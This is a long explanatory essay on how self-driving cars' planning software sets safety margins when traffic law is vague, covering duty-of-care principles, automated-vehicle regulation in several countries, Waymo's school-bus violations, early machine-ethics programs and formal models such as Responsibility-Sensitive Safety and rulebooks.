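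Under *Hardin*, whether a car may cross into the opposite lane depends on the word "safely", for which the court quoted dictionary definitions such as "free from harm or risk". No movement in traffic is free from risk, so a planner needs a numerical threshold, and the statute doesn't determine what it should be. The planner might estimate the probability that the opposite lane is clear, and engineers might let the car cross at 98% or only at 99.99%. If a fleet went round a million branches at exactly the lower threshold, it would meet an unexpected oncoming vehicle about 20,000 times. At the higher threshold, it would meet one about 100 times, but the cars would spend longer standing in the road, where someone might hit them from behind.

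Goodall points out that "obstruction" raises the same difficulty, because a vehicle's perception system is never completely certain. A large branch is clearly an obstruction and a plastic bag is not, but the bag can look like something solid. A cyclist at 20 km/h in one sense obstructs the cars behind her, but she has every right to be there.

Some traffic rules set precise limits that a planner can measure. A Florida court, for example, held that police could stop a driver for leaving a vehicle more than 12 inches from the kerb. But the rules that matter most for risk are vaguer. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state codes, requires drivers to keep a following distance and a speed that are "reasonable and prudent".

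### Conflicts and silences

Even precise rules can conflict. The law may require a driver behind a slow cyclist to leave a minimum distance when passing, stay to the right of a double line and avoid holding up traffic. On a narrow road, the driver can't do all three. The Uniform Vehicle Code resolves some conflicts, for example by allowing a driver to stop in an intersection when necessary to avoid other traffic. Where a code doesn't set a priority, somebody has to rank the rules. Engineers have formal methods for writing down a ranking, but those methods don't determine which ranking to choose.

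Traffic law often permits several options, and the car's cost function determines which one it takes. A car that moves 20 centimetres away from a truck and towards a small car breaks no rule. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car passing parked vehicles could often lawfully drive at 30, 40 or 50, although in the earlier example only the two lower speeds would have spared the child. A law that requires a metre of space for cyclists rules out passing at 0.8 metres but permits both 1.2 and 1.5.

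Goodall's *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) describes another such choice. An automated car may be able to accept a small risk to itself and its passengers to protect other road users from an equal or greater risk. For instance, it could stop in its lane to shield a fallen cyclist from the traffic behind. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers, so a company could usually program its cars either to stop or to drive on.

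### Duty of care

Defenders of the law can reply that these complaints are mostly about the traffic code, which is only part of the law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for this view. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and co-author, worked with Ford on the project. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law. The researchers wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving, and when, if ever, an automated car could ethically break a traffic law.

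D'Amato and colleagues base their answer on the duty of care that all road users owe one another. Under California's standard jury instructions, drivers must use reasonable care, look out for others and control their speed and movement. If swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision, a driver must consider it as well as braking. This duty applies even where the traffic code has no specific rule, so it fills many of the gaps that Goodall describes. D'Amato and colleagues regard all of driving law as a social contract, and conclude that a car that keeps to it has also met its ethical obligations.

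The law also says when a driver may break a traffic rule. In a California case about a driver who sped to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defence is called necessity, and its details vary by state. In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it intentionally, there must be no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues turn this into a rule for planners. The car may set aside a traffic rule only if:

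- a collision is imminent;
- the car cannot avoid it while obeying the rules;
- obeying them would lead to greater harm;
- breaking them does not violate the duty of care to another road user.

The planner keeps a minimum distance from everyone, which the researchers call the duty of care envelope. Under the last condition, if someone enters the envelope and a collision is imminent, the car must do what it can to avoid hitting that person, but it may not bring anyone else inside the envelope.

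In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps out in front of an automated car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes her and returns. If another car is coming, the automated car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, although it will still hit her. Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should be able to travel safely, and that nobody can predict the outcome of a crash well enough to know that swerving would do less harm.

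This protects bystanders, but it can endanger the pedestrian, because a car can enter the envelope without colliding. Suppose the envelope is one metre wide at the side and a swerve would leave 0.8 metres between the two cars. The rule forbids the swerve, so the car hits the pedestrian when it could have missed everyone. With an envelope of 0.7 metres, the car would have swerved, so her safety depends on a distance that engineers chose. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that too large an envelope can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres.

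Their principles don't always let Lin's car cross the line either. It can stop before the branch, so no collision is imminent and the necessity defence doesn't apply. If the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to get round an obstruction, the car may do so, as it may to pass a double-parked vehicle. If the code explicitly bans crossing, with no exception, the car has to wait. The researchers accept that strict compliance may make automated cars less mobile than human drivers, and they advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators.

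That is slower than letting each company decide which laws to ignore, but it has a large advantage. If automated cars obey the speed limit, a city can slow all of them by lowering it, whereas many human drivers would keep driving at the same speed. Gerdes therefore rejects the idea that automated cars should speed because people do.

The duty of care gives a fairly clear answer about drawing bystanders into a crash, but it leaves most everyday safety margins to engineers. Under the principles, where a rule needs interpretation, the planner should improve mobility as long as this presents no "unreasonable risk". This involves the same trade-off between time and safety as setting the weights in a cost function, and the law doesn't supply the weights. A jury can judge after a crash whether a driver was reasonable, but engineers need a number beforehand. Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's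 Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, says that a simple model can translate reasonableness into engineering terms while leaving developers some freedom to differ. Two companies could then both satisfy the duty of care even if one's vehicles passed cyclists at 1.2 metres and the other's at 1.5.

### What lawmakers have asked for

Legislators could fill these gaps with laws written for automated vehicles, and several have started. In Germany, which started early, a government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that automated vehicles are acceptable only if they cause less harm overall than human drivers. The commission put human life above animals and property, and ruled out choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex.

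The German Road Traffic Act has included similar requirements since 2021. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A planner could follow these rules by ranking injuries above property damage and leaving age out of its calculations. But the rules mainly concern harm that has become unavoidable, and don't specify how far a car should stay from a cyclist.

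A ban on weighing personal features doesn't guarantee equal protection. Hölzer explains that sensors have more trouble detecting smaller people, which puts children at a disadvantage before the planner makes any choice. Training data may also contain too few examples of some groups. To protect people equally, engineers have to label the data by type of person and check how well the system detects each type.

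The Act also deals with situations like Lin's branch. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. This works well when the car can stop and wait for an answer, as in Lin's example, but a supervisor can't approve how much distance the car leaves every time it passes something.

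In 2020, the European Commission's expert group made 20 non-binding recommendations. The first includes a test of fairness between groups: automated vehicles should not cause any category of road user more harm than a benchmark based on conventional driving. If crash records showed who was hurt, a regulator could use them to calculate this and identify a fleet that injured more wheelchair users than human drivers do. A vehicle's planning software could not calculate it when choosing the next trajectory, because the test applies to a fleet over many miles. The test also doesn't cover how to divide the safety gains once every group is at least as safe as before. The expert group recommended studying when automated vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules, but gave no formula for deciding.

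Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles. These must aim for safer roads overall and for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than a comparison with all drivers. The government began collecting evidence for the principles in June 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

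A planner can compute very little from "careful and competent" alone, because an engineer would first have to know how such a driver passes a cyclist or approaches a school. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have tried to define good driving for more than a century, but that no framework combines their many principles. The paper proposes one, called Drivership. Careful and competent drivers also differ in how they drive, so the standard could rule out bad driving and still permit a range of passing distances.

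United Nations rules come closer to what a planner needs, at least on motorways. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and the car has had enough time to see it moving across, the car must avoid a collision whenever

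$$\text{time to collision} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, the 6 is a braking rate and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, and the car has to avoid the collision only if it has more time than that. A braking rate of 7 would have lowered the limit to 1.06 seconds and required the car to avoid more collisions. The formula still contains a judgement about how much to demand of the car, but officials made that judgement in public and it applies to every manufacturer.

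City driving involves too many kinds of encounters to write a formula for each one. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relied largely on safety cases, in which a manufacturer argues from evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. A safety case can force a company to write down and defend the passing distance its planner uses, but the company still chooses that distance.

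### Passing a stopped school bus

A car with no apparent hardware fault can still break a clear traffic rule. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop signals on, and stay stopped. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to an email from the federal regulator to Waymo (Tanya Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked the company to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. In one case, a car went past "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Nobody had been injured.

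In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Its description of the defect also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. The software may therefore have made way for some buses as if they were priority vehicles, in which case two sensible rules conflicted.

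The company said it had finished updating the cars by mid-November. But on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo passed a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

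The law was clear here, but it was hard to apply because the car's software apparently could not reliably identify what was in front of it, and the person consulted was wrong. Engineers have to decide how much certainty to require before the car moves, and whether one worker's answer is enough. Since the car was empty, waiting until the arms folded in would have delayed only the drivers behind it, by about a minute at most, while a mistake could have killed a child. That is a strong reason to make the car wait whenever there is doubt. The incident also shows a weakness in the German arrangement for Lin's branch, because a human supervisor can approve a dangerous manoeuvre as well as a harmless one.

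In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six more. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March. That is encouraging, although citations cover only violations that somebody noticed and the authorities pursued.

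## What did early programs for moral reasoning achieve?

When traffic law doesn't specify a safety margin, engineers need another way to set it. Goodall looked for one in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways, and in moral modelling, the building of programs that reproduce or predict moral judgements. The programs he reviewed in 2014 came from medicine, engineering and the military, and none drove a car.

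Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote on the ethics of robots, divided the possible methods into top-down ones, which start from stated principles, and bottom-up ones, which learn from examples or human judgements. Goodall compares the choice to automatic translation, where programs that learned from examples did much better than rules written by experts. ALVINN, an early bottom-up driving project at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer after watching a human driver for two minutes. But a learning program can learn the wrong lesson, and a list of principles is never complete, so Wallach and Allen recommended combining the two methods.

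### Jeremy

Jeremy is a top-down program that takes its name from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He held that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain, the user lists the possible actions and the people each one affects. For each person, the user chooses an amount, from very displeasurable (−2) to very pleasurable (+2), and a likelihood, which counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for each action and displays the action with the highest total. (Goodall describes the product as intensity times duration times probability. The 2006 version asks for a single amount instead of the first two.)

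Suppose a car with four passengers could pass a cyclist closely. Each passenger would very likely (0.8) be somewhat pleased (1), which adds 4 × 1 × 0.8 = 3.2. The cyclist is unlikely (0.2) to suffer something terrible (2), which subtracts 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Passing scores 2.8 in total, so the car passes if waiting scores zero.

The scales are far too coarse for traffic. A serious injury counts as only twice as bad as a mild annoyance, while a 1 in 100 million chance of a crash counts as 1 in 5. Goodall suggests taking the numbers from crash models, which would correct both errors. But the program would still add up everyone's gains and losses, so enough passengers could outweigh any risk to the cyclist. Anderson and colleagues reject the theory for a similar reason, that it can permit violating one person's rights for the greater good.

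### W.D. and MedEthEx

The next program by Anderson and colleagues, W.D., follows the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them. He listed seven: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. When duties conflict, Ross leaves the decision to intuition, and Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. W.D. therefore takes integer scores for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and uses cases judged by experts to learn which duties should take priority. W.D. is a hybrid because people state the duties and the program learns their priorities.

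MedEthEx applies the method to one medical question, whether a doctor should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program learned from four cases. The table shows the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Experts' verdict |
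|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-held religious reasons | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A drug that eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, out of denial | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, out of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

The program searched for conditions that fit all four verdicts and none of their opposites. It found a sensible principle that nobody had written into it. Under this principle, the doctor should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. The principle also covers the other 14 combinations of scores that can arise.

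Anderson and colleagues argue that simple weights on the duties could not produce the same decisions. If $h$, $g$ and $a$ are the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires $3a > 4h + 4g$ and the chemotherapy case requires $a < h + g$. No positive weights satisfy both. This matters for vehicle planners because much of a typical cost function is a weighted sum.

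However, the result depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce the learned principle in all 18 cases. A weighted sum can therefore give one duty near-absolute priority, but only if that duty's scores can be large enough.

People still do most of the work in MedEthEx, because ethicists have to agree on the training cases and somebody has to score each new patient. *METHAD*, a later medical adviser, uses the same medical principles with a different learning technique.

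### From the clinic to the road

Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to assisted driving in *GenEth*. Their program used six training cases to learn when a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. In one case, the car should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and in another, it should leave control with a driver who is speeding to a hospital.

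Five ethicists then each answered 28 questions on four subjects, including driving, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. This was an easy test, because 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 85% of the time. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with it.

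The principle for driving has a serious flaw. One clause makes an action preferable if it better keeps the car in its lane, regardless of anything else. Another does the same for an action that better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards him. The lane clause makes taking control preferable and the harm clause makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect more cases to refine the principle.

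The same thing can happen with the cyclist, as the following example illustrates with invented scores and verdicts. The car can either pass or wait, and the two duties are protecting the cyclist and making progress.

| Room left for the cyclist | Passing: cyclist, progress | Waiting: cyclist, progress | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0, +1 | +1, −1 | Pass |
| 0.8 m | −2, +1 | +1, −1 | Wait |
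| 1.2 m | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | None yet |

The program tightens its conditions only as far as the two verdicts require. It learns that one action is preferable to another if either of these is true:

- it is at least 2 points better for the cyclist;
- it is at most 2 points worse for the cyclist and at most 1 point worse for progress.

These conditions give the right answers at 1.5 and 0.8 metres. At 1.2 metres, waiting meets the first condition because it is 2 points better for the cyclist, and passing meets the second because it is 2 points worse for her but better for progress. The program cannot choose between waiting and passing until the experts give a verdict on 1.2 metres, which is the kind of distance that people disagree about.

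Showing where the disagreement lies is useful, and Anderson and Anderson count it among the merits of their method. They also say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A program that gives medical advice can leave such decisions to the doctor, but a driverless car behind a cyclist can't avoid deciding, because it must either pass or wait.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

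Bruce McLaren's two programs give no verdicts. They use casuistry, which means reasoning about a new problem by comparing it with other cases.

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first codes each story as a set of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for those actions. The program matches similar reasons across the two stories and marks some as stronger, for example because they are unselfish or involve a relationship of trust. It then selects the most relevant similarities and differences and describes them in English.

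One comparison is between Victor, a lawyer who has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, and Terry, a baseball coach who learns that his star player is over the age limit. According to the program's text, fairness is a reason for honesty in both cases. It is a stronger reason for Victor, because a client places special trust in a lawyer, but Terry also has to set an example for children.

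Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's texts as if undergraduates had written them. The texts averaged just over 6 out of 10, compared with about 8 for two texts by people, although two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human ones. The graders complained that the program never considered what would follow if the facts were different.

SIROCCO takes a single coded case in engineering ethics and retrieves professional principles and past cases that may be relevant. It relies on links that experts made between abstract principles and the facts of earlier cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) reports that these links helped it outperform a program that searched the full text without them. In a 2006 article, McLaren observed that all ethical theories are hard to turn into programs without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation,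 which is a good reason for a program not to give a verdict.

A planner can't use a list of considerations because it has to pick a trajectory several times a second, but the engineers who set its passing distances could. If they had already decided how much room to give cyclists, a program like SIROCCO might retrieve that decision and the reasons for it when they decided the distance for wheelchair users.

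### The Metric of Evil

The US Army funded a program that was meant to help commanders choose the less evil of two courses of action. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, call it the Metric of Evil. The user estimates up to 27 consequences of each action, such as the number of civilians killed or cultural buildings destroyed, with a high and a low figure and a level of confidence. The user also enters whether each consequence is intended or merely foreseen. In simplified form, the evil of an action is

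$$E = \sum_i w_i\, I_i\, n_i^{D}$$

where $n_i$ is the size of a consequence, $w_i$ its weight and $I_i$ a factor for how intentional it is. The exponent $D$ determines how quickly evil grows with the number of people harmed.

To set the weights, the developers asked 35 experts to compare the sides in four historical conflicts. Twenty of the experts were from the army, and 15 were academics and religious professionals. The developers then adjusted the weights until the program matched the experts' verdicts as often as possible. The best fit put 90% of the weight on civilian deaths. It compared well with the experts' average judgements and did much better than chance.

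The other weights show that four cases can establish little. Captured or missing enemy soldiers received a weight of 3%, and wounded civilians received a weight of zero. It is hard to believe the experts thought wounding civilians didn't matter. On the road, where injuries far outnumber deaths, using such weights would leave out most of the harm.

The exponent on the number of deaths causes another problem for a fleet. Its best-fitting value was 0.5, so 100 deaths count only ten times as much as one. If a company chose a passing distance that led to the deaths of 100 cyclists, somebody would have to decide whether to count that policy as one action or each death as the result of a separate action. The total score would be 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

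Reed and Jones also acknowledge that the less evil of two actions may still be wrong, that some of the experts substituted their own definitions of evil, and that the program doesn't explain its verdicts.

Goodall takes MedEthEx and the Metric of Evil as evidence that a computer can settle ethical questions by itself, though he wants better calibration and a better treatment of uncertainty. His conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence supports, because the two programs show only that a computer can reproduce experts' verdicts in a narrow field once a person has described the situation in moral terms.

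### Goodall's three phases

In his companion paper on crashes, Goodall proposed introducing ethics into vehicles in three phases. He compared this to raising a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child is still learning to think about morality.

In Phase 1, which is top-down, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would openly agree on rules, so that carmakers could not quietly build in too much protection for their own passengers. The rules would cover widely accepted points, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users first. If two options involved similar injuries, the car would use an agreed safety metric, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover the situation, the car would brake and evade.

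Germany's law on driverless vehicles implements part of this phase, but it contains no metric for choosing between similar injuries. Researchers have also built planning software that follows ranked rules.

The fallback also has moral consequences. Braking can put a car at risk of being hit from behind, as with the branch in the road, and swerving can endanger people in the next lane. Goodall meant the fallback for emergencies. In everyday driving, the rules often leave a choice open, and a car that braked each time would make little progress.

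In phase 2, a neural network would learn from simulations and recordings of crashes and near crashes. People would score possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and the rules from phase 1 would remain as limits. Goodall wanted these people to judge how drivers ought to behave, because a network that only imitated drivers might learn to push another car into oncoming traffic to protect its own car.

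Waymo's system has a similar structure, with a learned model and a separate layer that checks it, but training with rewards and penalties is quite different from asking people for moral scores. Researchers have collected moral judgements from surveys and language models, but mostly outside working vehicles. Combining principles with learning still has supporters, and *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) recommends this hybrid approach for artificial intelligence as a whole.

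Phase 3 would require the car to explain its decisions in natural language. Goodall hoped to extract readable rules from the neural network, a technique that was still at the research stage. He wanted explanations because people can't make sure that a car won't repeat a behaviour unless they know what caused it. A bias towards the car's own passengers could also stay hidden in the network and show up only in years of crash statistics. Nobody can tell from Waymo's airbag figures, for example, whether its software favours passengers.

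GenEth met this requirement on a small scale. The clauses that select an action also serve as its explanation, and users can trace each clause back to the cases it was derived from. A large neural network does not guarantee this link between decision and explanation. A language model could easily write a plausible account of why a car passed a cyclist, but the account would be useful to an investigator only if it matched the calculation that controlled the car. This phase therefore remains the least developed of the three.

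### The two difficulties

One of the two main difficulties Goodall named in giving a vehicle ethics is stating society's values across a wide range of situations, when most research on morality covers single choices with known outcomes. The early programs avoided most of this difficulty by keeping to narrow questions on which experts agreed. Anderson and Anderson left probability out of their principles and expected other parts of the system to handle it. That may work for a medical adviser, but nearly every moral choice in ordinary driving is about probabilities.

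The other difficulty is expressing those values in terms that a computer can use, since it lacks a person's ability to interpret and draw analogies. In all these programs, people did the interpreting before the calculation began, such as deciding that a refusal was fully autonomous or that a consequence was intended. A car's sensors supply distances and speeds, so its engineers would have to specify when a pass counts as a serious violation of the duty to protect the cyclist. If they set that threshold at 1.2 metres, they have already chosen the passing distance and left little for the program to determine.

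## Can the choices be written as fixed rules?

The best-known fixed rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. In Goodall's version for cars, the first law forbids an automated vehicle from injuring a human being or, by doing nothing, letting one come to harm. A car that followed this law literally could not brake hard for a pedestrian, because sudden braking can give passengers whiplash. It also could not drive on, because that would let the pedestrian come to harm. Asimov invented the laws as a literary device to show the flaws in such a system of rules.

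An engineer could add an exception for whiplash, and another for the next problem. Goodall thinks this work would never end, because cars keep encountering freak accidents, new road designs and situations that nobody foresaw. Someone would also need the moral authority to say what is right in each case. Later proposals try to use only a few general rules, stated in quantities a car can measure.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

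The most influential proposal comes from three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. To avoid the freezing robot problem, their car allows only for what other people might reasonably do, not for everything they might physically do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five rules:

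- don't hit anyone from behind;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on your right of way;
- be careful where you can't see well;
- avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. The model imagines that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and only then brakes. With simplified symbols, the distance is

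$$d = v_r\,\rho + \frac{a\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front car and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\text{own}}$. The hardest braking assumed for the front car is $b_{\text{lead}}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

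Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and $a$ is 2 metres per second squared. The front car might brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car will brake at 4 or more. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car is set to brake at 6 or more instead, the minimum distance falls to 22 metres.

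The table adds two more sets of assumptions. The last column shows how many five-metre cars a full lane would carry at these distances.

| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car's own braking | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 27 m | 2,250 |
| Stops dead | 6 m/s² | 47 m | 1,380 |

The formula is the same in every row, but the assumed values determine how much safety people give up for traffic flow. If a car follows at 22 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car could hit it at up to 28 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, perhaps with different ones for robots, human drivers and icy roads.

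The assumed values also limit the car in front, because under the model a car must never brake harder than others expect. In the earlier example, a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car can brake at 10 m/s² but the agreed limit is 8 m/s², it hits her at 24 km/h instead of about 10 km/h. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² would reduce the impact speed, but every car behind would then have to follow at 27 metres instead of 22.

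### Never part of the cause

People often describe the aim of RSS as a car that is never to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident. In their model, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond as the rules require once the distance became unsafe.

There is a proof that if everyone follows the rules, nobody crashes. Two cars can't collide without first getting too close, and once they do, the rules require a response that separates or stops them in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars following one another, using software that checks mathematical proofs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a good crash record, but only as long as everyone behaves as the model assumes.

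A car can satisfy RSS and still leave people in avoidable danger. In one of Mobileye's examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light against her. The car has a green light, so under RSS it may drive past at normal speed, and it is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop. That may well be the right legal verdict, but a good driver would slow down if she were seven years old and bouncing a ball.

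Some crashes have no clearly responsible party. Suppose a car follows another on a motorway at the minimum distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind can't stop in time and hits the stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the rear car did nothing wrong, because it may assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The driver who swerved was at fault but wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that preventing such a crash would take a gap of about 45 metres at 108 km/h, and they reject that distance because ordinary drivers keep much less.

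How a car allows for hidden people depends on another assumed value, the fastest speed at which someone might emerge. Suppose a child is standing out of sight, one metre to the side of the car's path, and the car brakes as in the earlier example. If her assumed top speed is 1 metre per second, a car doing 40 km/h can always either stop in time or get past before she reaches its path (ignoring the length of the car). If it is 2 metres per second, the car has to slow to 15 km/h, and if it is 3 metres per second, a gentle run, the car has to slow to 7 km/h. A rule to be careful where visibility is poor doesn't specify which of these speeds the car should choose.

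For passing a cyclist, RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. If the car and the cyclist might each drift towards the other for half a second, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, and then correct at the same rate, each moves 25 centimetres. The car must leave half a metre plus a small margin. Doubling both rates increases the half metre to a metre. The formula doesn't include the car's forward speed, so unless regulators set stricter values for faster roads, RSS requires the same gap at 30 km/h as at 80 km/h. Hitting the cyclist at 80 km/h would be far worse, but the RSS formulas are based on how collisions come about and don't include how much harm they do.

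*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as drawing a line between assertive driving, which it permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids. The paper calls both notions fundamentally social because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard based on a similar idea, IEEE 2846. IEEE's working group explains that the standard lists the minimum assumptions a safety model has to consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. It leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe. A companion guide from 2025 describes ways to identify and check values for the assumptions. An amendment adds lane changes and, IEEE says, more types of road user. Its approved draft went on sale in May 2026, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). The report names eight voting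 members of the group, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Mobileye's researchers wanted public authorities to choose the values, so the standard does only part of what they asked for.

### Ranking the rules

RSS mostly separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. A car also needs a way to choose when every option breaks some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used in its automated cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. For a speed limit, this could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority.

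One of their examples is a car that comes up to an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories.

| Rule | Drive up to it and stop | Squeeze past in the lane | Cross the line | Cross by a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Leave enough room | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Stay in the lane | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Keep the path short | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

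Suppose the rules are ranked in the order the table lists them. The car first discards stopping, because it violates the blockage rule, and then squeezing past, because it leaves too little room. Both remaining trajectories cross the line, so the lane rule doesn't distinguish between them, and the car takes the shorter one. If staying in the lane ranks above leaving enough room, the car discards stopping and then both trajectories that cross the line, so it squeezes past. Censi and colleagues tested both rankings with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and their planner made the same choices.

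Engineers can also leave two rules unranked until someone decides which takes priority. This is useful for regulation because a government could set the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues say engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability.

Another of their tests shows how much those priorities matter. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead and move slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car is doing 34 km/h and can't avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher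 speed.

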